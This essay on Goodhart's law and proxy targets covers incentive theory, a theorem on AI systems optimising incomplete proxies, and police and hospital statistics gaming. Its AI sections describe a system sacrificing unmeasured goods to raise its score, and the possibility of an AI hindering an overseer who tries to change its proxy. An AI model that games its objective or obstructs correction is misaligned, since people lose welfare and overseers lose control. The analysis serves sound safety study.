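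Boettger and Greer (1994) responded to Kerr's word "folly" in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward scheme that looks inconsistent may be sensible. By then economists had worked out when it makes sense to reward A at all.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written and spoken expression in favour of the basic skills that are tested. Some teachers also cheated, including one in South Carolina who gave students the answers in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. But the opponents' argument applies even to honest teachers,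 because their time is limited.

In the model, a teacher spends *t*₁ hours on tested skills and *t*₂ hours on untested ones. The school sees only a score, which equals *t*₁ plus random error, and pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each point. The teacher adds hours to each task until the tiredness and lost leisure from another hour would outweigh the bonus it earns. Untested work earns no bonus, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit, so she does some of it anyway.

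A higher bonus leads her to spend more time on tested skills. If that makes her other work more tiring, she will do less of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she spends four hours a week on each task without a bonus, and that each increase in the bonus adds two hours of tested work and takes away one hour of other work. Students need both, so let the value of the teaching be the product of the two numbers. It starts at 4 × 4 = 16, rises to 6 × 3 = 18, returns to 8 × 2 = 16 and then drops to 10 × 1 = 10. The score improves at every step, even though the third increase leaves the teaching worth less than it was without a bonus.

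Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of another hour on tested skills, and B₂ the value of another hour on untested ones. The C terms describe how much harder an hour on one task makes a further hour on the same task (C₁₁ and C₂₂) or on the other (C₁₂). The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of untested hours the teacher gives up for each extra tested hour, which is one half in the example. The numerator is therefore the value of an extra tested hour minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator grows with the teacher's dislike of risk (*r*) and the luck in the scores (σ²), because the school must compensate her for an uncertain income.

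The top line can be zero or negative, and paying no bonus may then be best, even if basic skills are valuable and the tests measure them perfectly. In the extreme case, how burdensome the teacher finds her work depends only on her total hours, whichever task she spends them on. Any bonus, however small, then makes her move all her time to tested skills. On a fixed wage she doesn't mind how she divides the hours she is willing to work, so the school can ask for a sensible mixture. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage beats any bonus in this case, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

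The same formula supports bonuses when effort on one task makes the other easier. If students who read well are easier to teach to think, C₁₂ may be negative, and a reward for basic skills will increase both kinds of teaching. The dispute over test-based pay therefore depends partly on how the two kinds of teaching affect each other, which the model cannot determine.

Fast-food chains fit the model fairly well. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, but managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the long-term value of the business and so has reason to protect it, whereas a hired manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down. Home-remodelling contracts seldom include penalties for delay, although commercial building contracts often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom think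 this is because commercial buyers can check quality more easily. But they concede that homeowners also change their plans more often, which would make a deadline hard to enforce, so the difference between the contracts is weak evidence for the model.

Another remedy is to put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives, and the rest into another with weak ones. By this reasoning, the American army in Vietnam should not have asked the same officer both to kill guerrillas and to win over villagers. The fixed-wage remedy is less promising for machines. It relies on people's willingness to do some of the unmeasured work without a reward, which a program designed solely to maximize a score lacks.

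### Four ways for a measure to lose its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four effects, all of which weaken the statistical link between a measure and a goal. They call the simplest one *regressional*. Anyone who picks the highest scores also tends to pick scores that errors have raised, so the top-rated hamlets in Vietnam probably included many whose advisers had been too optimistic. If half the variation in a score is random error, something that scores 20 points above average will on average be only 10 points better than average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the harm is limited because in their simple model a higher score still indicates a better result on average.

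An *extremal* effect occurs when a relationship that held over the usual range breaks down beyond it, as when extra crop yield improved health less once people had enough calories. A *causal* effect occurs when the people in charge break the link by intervening. Tanzanian officials did this when they raised the number of people in villages by force, without reproducing what had made the voluntary villages work.

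An *adversarial* effect requires someone with different aims, such as the Chinese officials who made up record harvests. Another example is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras to collect it.

The effects often occur together. The classification is less useful for goods that a measure never included, such as the soil under a German spruce plantation. Analyzing those goods requires a model of what happens to whatever the target leaves out.

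### A theorem about omitted goods

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that optimizes an incomplete measure. In the model, the world is a list of goods, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. Each good also has a floor below which it cannot fall. A designer gives the system a proxy that counts only some of the goods. The system then changes the world gradually, always within these limits, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

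If this process settles, every omitted good ends at its floor. As long as one is above its floor, the system can get a higher score by reducing that good slightly and using the freed resources to increase a good that the proxy counts, so the process has not settled.

An invented example shows what this can do to welfare. It has three goods, *a*, *b* and *c*, with a total budget of 30 units and a minimum of 1 unit of each. Welfare is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so an extra unit of a good adds more welfare when there is little of it. The proxy counts only *a*. The world starts at (4, 4, 4), which uses 12 of the 30 units and gives welfare of 4.16.

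The system first spends the 18 spare units on *a* and reaches (22, 4, 4), which raises welfare to 5.86. To increase *a* further, it has to take units from *b* and *c*. It ends at (28, 1, 1), where welfare is 3.33, lower than at the start. The proxy rises from 4 to 28 without ever falling. The best use of the budget is (10, 10, 10), which gives welfare of 6.91.

The early success is not part of the theorem and depends on a further assumption, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call efficiency. An efficient system does not waste resources or take from omitted goods when it could get the same score without doing so. An inefficient system might have reduced *b* and *c* first, and people would have noticed the damage sooner.

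Their main theorem concerns how bad the end can be. It requires that, for any level of welfare, the set of affordable states at least that good be compact. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually either exceeding the budget or pushing welfare below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when any incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. However low a level of welfare someone names, the system will eventually push welfare below it if the floor of an omitted good is low enough. In the example, a floor of 0.1 instead of 1 would bring final welfare down to −1.21, and a floor of 0.01 would bring it down to −5.81. (The example bends the theorem's assumptions slightly, because logarithms exist only for positive numbers.)

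The theorem also assumes that the system can sacrifice every good the proxy omits to get more of what the proxy counts. Real institutions can rarely do that. The plant breeders of the Green Revolution measured yields and not infant survival, but they had no way to raise yields by harming infants' health, and survival improved. A more capable optimizer might find more ways to make such trade-offs, which gives some support to the fear that AI would do worse than human planners with the same target.

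### What an overseer needs to see

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should keep changing proxies, not that proxies are useless. In a second version of the model, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and can switch the system off or give it a new proxy.

This helps only under certain conditions. If the system may waste resources, it could destroy much of an omitted good for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If it is efficient, the person should choose a proxy that counts the goods with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning those that add most to welfare per unit of resources. Increases in the proxy then improve welfare as long as the world stays close to where it was when she chose it. She has to update the proxy before the world moves too far, so a system that works twice as fast needs inspection about twice as often.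 Chinese planners relied on outdated harvest figures and adjusted far too slowly.

Suppose an overseer checks the system in the example after it has moved from (22, 4, 4) to (24, 3, 3), and notices that *b* is falling. Welfare has dropped from 5.86 to 5.38. She could switch the system off and still be better off than at the start. She could instead use the best procedure in the paper, in which the proxy counts only the goods with the highest and lowest sensitivity and the system leaves the others unchanged. She first asks for the best balance of *a* and *b*, which gives (13.5, 13.5, 3) and welfare of 6.30. She then asks for the best balance of *a* and *c*, which gives (8.25, 13.5, 8.25) and welfare of 6.82. Further updates approach the maximum of 6.91.

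The system must leave the remaining good alone. If she only added *b* to the proxy and did nothing about *c*, the system would end at (14.5, 14.5, 1), where welfare is 5.35, slightly lower than when she intervened.

Now suppose the overseer can see *a* and *c* but not *b*. She notices *c* falling and adds it to the proxy, so the system pursues ln *a* + ln *c*. The table assumes that the system balances *a* and *c* before taking any more from *b*.

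| State (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Welfare she can see | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| (22, 4, 4), spare resources used | 4.48 | 5.86 |
| (24, 3, 3), she adds *c* | 4.28 | 5.38 |
| (13.5, 3, 13.5), *a* and *c* balanced | 5.21 | 6.30 |
| (14.5, 1, 14.5), proxy at its maximum | 5.35 | 5.35 |

Her correction works at first, but the last change looks to her like a small improvement when it is really a large loss. She could inspect the world every minute and still miss it. The loss of zinc and iron from Indian rice was hidden in this way.

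The model also assumes that one person has both the information and the power to act on it. In several of the historical disasters, including the Soviet and Chinese famines, the people who had the information lacked that power. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise a related danger, that an AI system might hinder the person trying to change its proxy, but they assume in their mathematics that it does not.

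### Neth's objections and his alternative conditions

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), agrees that pursuing a proxy often ends badly but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation. One of his objections is that the main theorem predicts harm only if the floors are low enough, and they might not be. If the floor in the example were 2 instead of 1, the system would finish at (26, 2, 2) with welfare of 4.64, up from 4.16 at the start.

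He also objects that compactness excludes any scale of welfare with a lowest possible value. If someone converted every welfare figure into a number between 0 and 1 while keeping the states in the same order, the system would do the same things, and people would still prefer (4, 4, 4) to (28, 1, 1). Yet compactness would fail, because the new scale has a lowest possible value. A condition that depends on the choice of scale cannot be what makes proxies harmful.

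Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted good is above its floor. Since the system drives all omitted goods to their floors, it cannot reach a best state. The example meets this condition because its best state is (10, 10, 10). But missing the best state is a mild failure, and a proxy that misses it may still be better than doing nothing.

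*Actual Balance* is more demanding. It requires that some omitted good is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than today. If this holds, fully optimizing the proxy must leave people worse off than they are now. The example meets the condition when it starts from (22, 4, 4), because the highest utility achievable with *b* at its floor is 5.35, less than the current 5.86. It fails the condition when it starts from (4, 4, 4), because current utility is then only 4.16. Yet pursuing *a* alone from (4, 4, 4) still lowers utility to 3.33, so Actual Balance guarantees harm but is not necessary for it.

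The condition is easier to meet when things are already going well. India in the 1960s was more like (4, 4, 4), so pursuing yield alone could do a lot of good. Neth's reasoning therefore supports caution most strongly where a society already has a tolerable balance of the things it values and cannot measure them all.

His framework also shows when better measurement is worthwhile. In the example, welfare is 6.91 − 3.33 = 3.58 lower when *a* is pursued instead of true welfare. Measuring and pursuing all three goods is the better choice if the work of doing so reduces welfare by less than 3.58. Otherwise, pursuing the proxy is better. Compared with leaving the world at (4, 4, 4), pursuing the proxy lowers welfare by only 0.83.

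Neth also doubts the updating procedure, because it requires someone who can measure every good and its effect on welfare, and such a person would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once gives some protection, but they may all miss the same thing. He prefers a looser rule he calls "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best proxy they can find, stop if things get worse, and look for a better one. They need to know only whether welfare is rising or falling. The rule doesn't guarantee improvement, since welfare may fall from the start, but it limits the loss.

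Even that much can be hard to know. Neth points out that harm may arrive late, and that welfare may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster. Unrelated events can also make a change look better than it is, as the end of India's drought did for the new seeds.

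## Crime statistics as police targets since 1994

Neth's advice to stop when things get worse requires a reliable sign that they are getting worse. A police chief may not have one, because the chief judges commanders by crime totals, and the commanders' own officers write the crime reports. Christiano uses the gap between reported and actual crime as an example in his essay on AI.

New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, introduced CompStat (short for "compare statistics") in 1994. Staff compiled crime figures for each precinct every week and plotted them on computer maps, so that commanders could see where offences clustered and send officers there. At regular meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders about the figures in front of their colleagues. City Journal's *Compstat and Its Enemies*, a defence of the system, uses the word "grill" for this questioning. The most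 important figures were for seven serious offences, known as index crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft.

A commander who sees this week's burglaries on a map can respond sooner than one who gets a total at the end of the year. But he can also lower the reported total without preventing any burglaries. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) collects retired New York officers' descriptions of how this was done. One recalled a commander suggesting that a burglary was really a criminal trespass. Another had seen a robbery split into a theft and an assault, both misdemeanours that did not count as index crimes. Officers recorded thefts as "lost property", or understated the value of stolen goods to keep the theft below the threshold for grand larceny.

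Officers could also avoid writing a report. Adrian Schoolcraft, a Brooklyn patrolman, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim was willing to come back to the station. The instruction broke the department's rules, and it must have put off many victims who wanted to go home.

### What retired officers reported

John Eterno, a former New York police officer, and the political scientist Eli Silverman first surveyed retired officers ranked captain or above. In *NYPD's Compstat* (2010), they asked whether pressure to lower crime had made the statistics less accurate. More than a hundred of the retired officers knew of unethical changes to crime complaints, according to a New York Times report quoted by The Society Pages.

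The second survey, in March 2012, covered all ranks. Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retirees, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770 of them. Only 5.9 per cent came from captains or above. The researchers asked whether each officer personally knew of any instance in which someone changed crime reports to make the numbers look better. In other questions, they asked how much pressure precinct staff felt, on a scale from 1 to 10.

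| Year of retirement | Knew of altered reports | Pressure to downgrade index crimes | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Police were evidently manipulating crime figures before 1994. In CompStat's early years, the pressure to downgrade crimes hardly changed, and the pressure to be accurate rose slightly. The pressure to downgrade rose sharply after 2001. One possible reason, which the survey cannot test, is that CompStat compared each precinct with its own figures from the year before, so a commander who had already made the easy reductions still had to find more.

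The survey's wording also exaggerates the change. Officers who retired in 1994 or later were asked only about events from 1994 onwards, so someone who left in 1996 had two years to report on and someone who left in 2010 had sixteen. This difference could account for part of the jump from 34.5 to 55.5 per cent. It does not explain why the oldest group, who could draw on their whole careers, reported the least manipulation, and it does little to explain the higher pressure scores.

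The survey also does not give a rate of false reports. An officer who knew of one doctored burglary and an officer who saw them every week would both have answered yes, although those who answered yes could say roughly how many instances they knew of, and 371 chose "five or more". The researchers were not neutral either. Silverman and Eterno disclose in *Expert Report* that Schoolcraft's lawyers retained them both as experts in his lawsuit against the city.

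Eterno and colleagues also cite hospital records as evidence against the police figures. Emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90 per cent between 1999 and 2006, from 25,181 to 47,779, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Some of that rise could come from better record-keeping. The hospital records show only 224 visits for firearm assaults in 1999, a year in which New York had more than 600 homicides, most of them shootings, so they must have left out a great many gunshot victims.

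The police department resisted outside checks for years. When Mark Pomerantz, who chaired the city's commission on police corruption, asked to see crime reports, the department refused. The mayor supported the department, and Pomerantz resigned in 2005. After the first survey and press coverage of Schoolcraft's tapes, Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors in 2011 to review how the department audited its figures, and one of them died before they finished.

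DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reports that the committee called the audit programme "robust" and "professional" but found that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts. The committee wrote that supervisors there might not be checking reports properly or, at worst, might be complicit in the downgrading. According to Morganteen (2013), it also recommended a formal system of external review. The committee had studied the department's audits from 2009 to 2011 without examining the crime complaints themselves, so it could judge how well the department looked for errors but not how many it missed.

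### Crime in New York really did fall

In *The City That Became Safe* (2012), the criminologist Franklin Zimring checked the police figures against records the police did not control. Health officials count homicides from death certificates, and their totals closely matched those of the police. Insurance claims for stolen cars also confirmed a very large fall in car theft. Both crimes are hard to downgrade, so the comparisons are weaker evidence about assault and larceny, where officers have more discretion.

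The Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?* notes that Zimring's research seems at odds with the survey of retired officers, but both can be right. The department claimed that index crime had fallen by about 80 per cent since 1990, so for every 100 crimes it recorded then, it later recorded about 20. Suppose it recorded every crime in 1990 but later left out one in five. The true number would then be 25, and crime would have fallen by 75 per cent. For the true fall to be only 50 per cent, the police would have to be hiding 30 of every 50 crimes. Widespread cheating is therefore compatible with a large fall in crime.

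CompStat may not have caused New York's fall in crime. Homicides in the city began to fall after 1990, before the system existed, and crime also fell in cities that policed differently. Researchers still disagree about how much the police contributed to the decline.

### England and Wales lose and rebuild their figures

British governments began setting numerical targets for burglary, vehicle crime and robbery in the late 1990s, around the time they set targets for hospital waits. In 2002 the police adopted a national recording standard, under which an officer should normally record a crime if the victim's account makes it more likely than not that one took place. Outside auditors checked compliance until 2007. The home secretary, Theresa May, abolished the national targets in 2010, but many forces kept their own. In London, the mayor's office wanted seven common offences cut by 20 per cent.

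Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask tens of thousands of people each year about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. In January 2013 the Office for National Statistics gave the first clear warning about the police figures when it reported that police-recorded crime had been falling faster than the survey's estimates since about 2007. The two measures had previously moved together, so the most likely explanation was that officers had become less careful about recording what victims told them.

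In late 2013 James Patrick, a constable and analyst in London's Metropolitan Police, told a parliamentary committee how officers downgraded crimes or failed to record them. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" mark, its guarantee of quality, from police-recorded crime. In its April report, *Caught Red-Handed*, the committee blamed numerical targets for giving officers a reason to misrecord crime and urged forces to abandon them.

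That November the police inspectorate published an estimate that the police failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was about a third for violent offences and about a quarter for sexual offences. Inspectors had checked records of what the public told the police to see whether officers recorded the crimes. The inspectorate blamed poor training and supervision as well as pressure from targets, so not all of the under-recording was gaming.

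Recording then improved, from about 80 per cent of reported crimes in 2014 to about 92 per cent by the inspectorate's later estimates. But better recording makes crime appear to rise. If victims report 1,000 crimes one year and 950 in a later year, and the share that police record goes up from 80 to 92 per cent, recorded crime rises from 800 to 874. That is an increase of 9 per cent, although reported crime fell by 5 per cent. A force still working to a target for reducing recorded crime would have been penalised for recording it more accurately. Recorded violence in England and Wales did rise steeply after 2014, while the survey showed no comparable increase.

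The Office for Statistics Regulation, which now awards the quality mark, reviewed police crime recording in 2024 and found that it had improved substantially. But a decade after the scandal, the figures still did not have the mark. The survey remains the better guide to long-term trends in the crimes it covers.

### The dispute over Washington's figures

Washington's police adopted parts of CompStat in 2002. In August 2025 President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, took temporary control of its police and claimed that the city had published fake crime numbers. The Justice Department and Congress opened investigations that month.

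In December the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee accused the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to lower the published figures and punishing those who reported increases. The majority based the accusation on interviews with eight current and former district commanders, and said Smith also encouraged the use of intermediate charges that did not appear in the public totals (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report*, 2025). The committee's Democrats drew a different conclusion from the same testimony, saying the commanders all agreed that crime had fallen significantly since 2023 (Lybrand, *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*, 2026). Smith denied any wrongdoing and resigned.

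The United States attorney's office found that the police had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower. Neither that office nor the House committee found grounds for criminal charges, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026). After its own investigation, the police department proposed dismissing 13 officers. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* describes the unpublished 554-page file, in which investigators accuse several officials of pressuring officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences. The investigators concluded that Smith's treatment of her staff had done serious harm, but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. A lawyer for one of the accused officers told the Washington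 Post that revising reports was common practice, according to Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*.

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) examines why false classifications could have gone unnoticed. It traces much of the problem to 2013, when the department closed, and did not replace, an independent unit that compared each report's classification with the officer's account of events. Authorised users could also change the offence on an approved report without notifying the officer who wrote it. The software logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs. In August 2025, a supervisor who thought three calls concerned one event told a dispatcher to log them under a single number. The calls concerned three separate burglaries,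 and the error was discovered only because the dispatcher asked about it.

The inspector general did not test whether past figures were accurate, so nobody has published a reliable estimate of how far they were wrong. According to the Justice Department, homicides fell from 274 in 2023 to 128 in 2025, so the city very likely became safer, but robbery and assault may not have fallen as much as the police claimed. The same uncertainty affects any judgement of Trump's intervention, because if the police understated crime beforehand, a before-and-after comparison would understate the intervention's effect.

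Later figures are no easier to interpret. IBTimes UK's *'We Haven't Had a Murder in a Long Time'* (2026) gives police counts up to 2 December 2026, when homicides were down by 26 per cent on the year before but recorded assaults with a dangerous weapon were up by 36 per cent. Such assaults may have become more common, but officers may also have stopped recording them as less serious offences after taking compulsory classification training that February.

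### What exposed the false figures

Evidence that commanders could not edit exposed the cheating. Homicide is the hardest crime to hide, because there is a body and a medical examiner who does not work for the precinct. But homicides are rare, and a commander can deliberately undercount thefts without changing the homicide count. Victim surveys cover common crimes, including those that officers never recorded, but they reach too few people in any one district to identify a dishonest commander.

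Whistleblowers can supply the names and methods that a survey lacks, but they often suffer greatly for it. Fellow officers took Schoolcraft from his home to a hospital, which held him in a psychiatric ward for six days. Washington officers told the inspector general's staff that they were afraid to raise concerns about crime reporting and had no way to do so anonymously.

Auditors can measure the problem from the original records, but the result depends on which records they start with. Chicago's Office of Inspector General compared officers' written accounts with the offence codes they had assigned and found errors in 3.1 per cent of a sample of assault-related incidents. This comparison can reveal a robbery coded as a theft, but not an account the officer falsified or a victim the officer sent away. The English inspectors found far more missing crime, partly because they started with calls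 from the public.

Washington's police have agreed to set up an independent review unit, which they expect to be fully working by the start of 2027. They declined to have it compare emergency calls with crime reports because, they said, call operators are not trained in the criminal code and officers at the scene often classify incidents differently. The inspector general replied that such differences are not errors in themselves, and asked the department to reconsider because the comparison could reveal calls that never led to a crime report.

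## Waiting-time targets in public health services since 2000

English health ministers judged hospital managers on figures from the managers' own staff, much as police chiefs judged precinct commanders. In 2001 the government began giving National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars. It later extended the ratings to the rest of the NHS, including ambulance services. Each rating used about 50 measures, but a few key targets, mainly for waiting times, counted most. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as government by "targets and terror" and likens it to Soviet planning.

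Managers had reason to fear a rating of no stars. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that twelve hospitals got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one hospital with no stars, nurses asked for changing rooms because strangers accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Hospitals with three stars got more freedom from central control.

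Three limits on waiting mattered most. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From December 2004, emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival, and this requirement was lowered to 95 per cent in November 2010. The longest permitted wait for planned hospital treatment fell in steps from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, as the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want* explains. The limits remained after the star ratings ended in 2005.

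### Gaming at eight minutes and four hours

Ambulance services' recorded performance against the eight-minute target improved quickly. Three of 32 services met it in 2000–01, before the ratings covered them, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Less urgent calls had no eight-minute target, and in each year only one service reached 75 per cent of them in eight minutes.

Some of the reported improvement was false. If times are recorded accurately, the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as the times get longer. Inspectors found that about a third of services had too many responses at or just under eight minutes and too few just over, because staff had "corrected" the times by hand. Services also decided for themselves which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls they put there ranged from less than 10 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Ambulance staff alleged that control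 rooms upgraded calls they could reach in time and downgraded the others, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

Ambulance services also responded to the target in ways the rules allowed. Some reportedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more calls within eight minutes. Dispatchers also sent several vehicles to one patient. The National Audit Office reported in *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011) that services were reaching 74.3 per cent of category A calls in time by 2009–10, but it blamed the focus on speed for millions of unnecessary ambulance journeys.

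Bevan and Hood describe emergency departments that brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. A separate rule required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said they had.

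The worst case of harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred in a hospital eye department that met its target honestly. The department shortened the wait for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. An audit of new patients' waiting times would have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from neglecting care outside the target.

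### Shorter waits and fewer deaths

Gwyn Bevan helped to document all this, but in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) he answered no, and the ambulance figures show why. Inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections to response times added no more than 6 percentage points to a service's score, while scores had risen by up to 20 points since 1999. If a service went from 55 to 75 per cent and 6 points of the rise came from altered times, its crews still reached 14 more of every 100 such patients within eight minutes. The estimate covers only altered times, however, so services that reclassified calls may have improved by less.

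Patients whose hearts have stopped benefit greatly from a faster response. In Scotland in the 1990s, 6 per cent of those ambulance crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that this would rise to between 8 and 10 per cent if crews arrived within five to eight minutes. The chance of survival does not drop suddenly at eight minutes, so a crew that takes nine minutes instead of 12 also helps the patient, but it still misses the eight-minute target.

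Scotland also offered a comparison for planned operations. It had the same kind of health service as England, but after gaining control of its health policy in 1999 it didn't publish waits for each hospital or threaten managers with dismissal. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) measured the change in England's share of long waits between the late 1990s and 2000–04, and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same years. Relative to Scotland, England cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, more than nine months by 35 per cent and more than a year by 60 per cent.

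Scotland's published figures were also misleading. They left out patients who had put off treatment or whose cases doctors considered less urgent, and in December 2002 such groups made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting. The published figures showed almost nobody in Scotland waiting more than a year, but the share was more than a tenth when the missing patients were included. Propper and her co-authors therefore repeated the comparison with unpublished data and with records of patients who had entered hospital, and found that England improved more than Scotland in every version.

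The economists' design can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions and publicity that came with them. England also hired more staff in these years, and when the economists allowed for staffing, the estimated fall in the share of waits over six months shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 3.7. They had no data on the quality of care. They valued the time saved at about £58 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget, though they counted only waiting beyond six months.

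*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the four-hour limit in emergency departments shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent. No good records exist from before the limit, so the economists estimated its effects from the spike in departures just before four hours. They plotted how many patients left after each length of stay, using 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. They then drew a smooth curve through the parts of the plot well away from four hours to estimate how many patients would have left at each point without the limit.

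The surplus just before four hours consists of patients whom staff would otherwise have kept an average of 59 minutes longer. Gruber and colleagues then compared deaths among everyone who left in the hour before the limit with the number they would expect from that mix of patients. Deaths within 30 days were 14 per cent lower than expected. The reduction was 3 per cent after a year, partly because many more patients had died of all causes by then.

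Doctors also admitted more patients than they otherwise would have, in many cases apparently just to meet the waiting-time target. These patients got little treatment on the wards, but the admissions raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Patients did leave the emergency department sooner and come under the care of other staff, though a hospital administrator could fairly call this gaming. Falsifying the recorded times would have done nothing for them. The economists looked for false times by checking the last digits of the recorded minutes and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of the times.

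The result assumes that staff did not choose healthier patients to hurry. If they did, deaths among patients dealt with before the limit would look low even if speed had saved nobody. The hurried patients resembled the rest in age and other recorded characteristics, but doctors can see things at the bedside that are not in the database. The study also treats the hospitals' staff and computer systems as fixed, so it measures the effect of the deadline's pressure but not the effect of changes hospitals made to meet it.

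The extra admissions could also explain the lower mortality. However, deaths fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, and did not fall further where admissions rose more. The economists acknowledge in their VoxEU summary that the comparison with admissions is not causal. Research on more than five million English patients between 2016 and 2018 also linked longer waits to higher mortality, with one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, as reported in HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*.

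### Neglect in Stafford and false lists in Phoenix

Care can be terrible at one hospital even when targets help patients on average. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, lay in soiled sheets and went without help to eat or drink. The barrister Robert Francis, who led two inquiries, concluded in 2013 that the trust had put waiting targets, balanced accounts and promotion to a more independent status ahead of acceptable care. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told him that senior nurses had ordered staff to falsify waiting times. She had filed about a hundred reports of poor care, with little result.

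It is uncertain how much the four-hour limit was to blame for this neglect. Every English emergency department had the same limit, and most did not neglect patients in this way. Stafford had also cut more than 150 posts to save £10 million, and a shortage of nurses would have led to poor care under any target. Francis warned that nobody could safely infer the number of needless deaths from the mortality statistics, although newspapers reported 400 to 1,200. The targets' influence is clearest in what managers and regulators failed to notice. Regulators approved the trust's promotion in February 2008, shortly before another agency began to investigate its death rate.

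The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, set a target of giving patients an appointment within 14 days and considered the results when reviewing managers' performance. In 2014 Sam Foote, a doctor who had retired from its Phoenix hospital, revealed that staff there were keeping veterans off the official waiting list. The department's inspector general found about 1,700 veterans waiting for care who were not on the list. He also checked 226 first appointments for which the hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days, and found that the true average was 115.

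News reports said that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspector general's final report identified 28 patients who had significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays caused the deaths. The secretary of veterans affairs, Eric Shinseki, had already resigned. An internal audit that June found that about one in eight scheduling staff across the country had been told to enter a false date for when the patient wanted to be seen. It also found that the 14-day target was unattainable with the doctors available, and the department dropped it. England's targets had come with large increases in funding, so managers there could often meet them by treating people faster, whereas in Phoenix it was much easier to falsify the list.

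### Paying family doctors for some kinds of care

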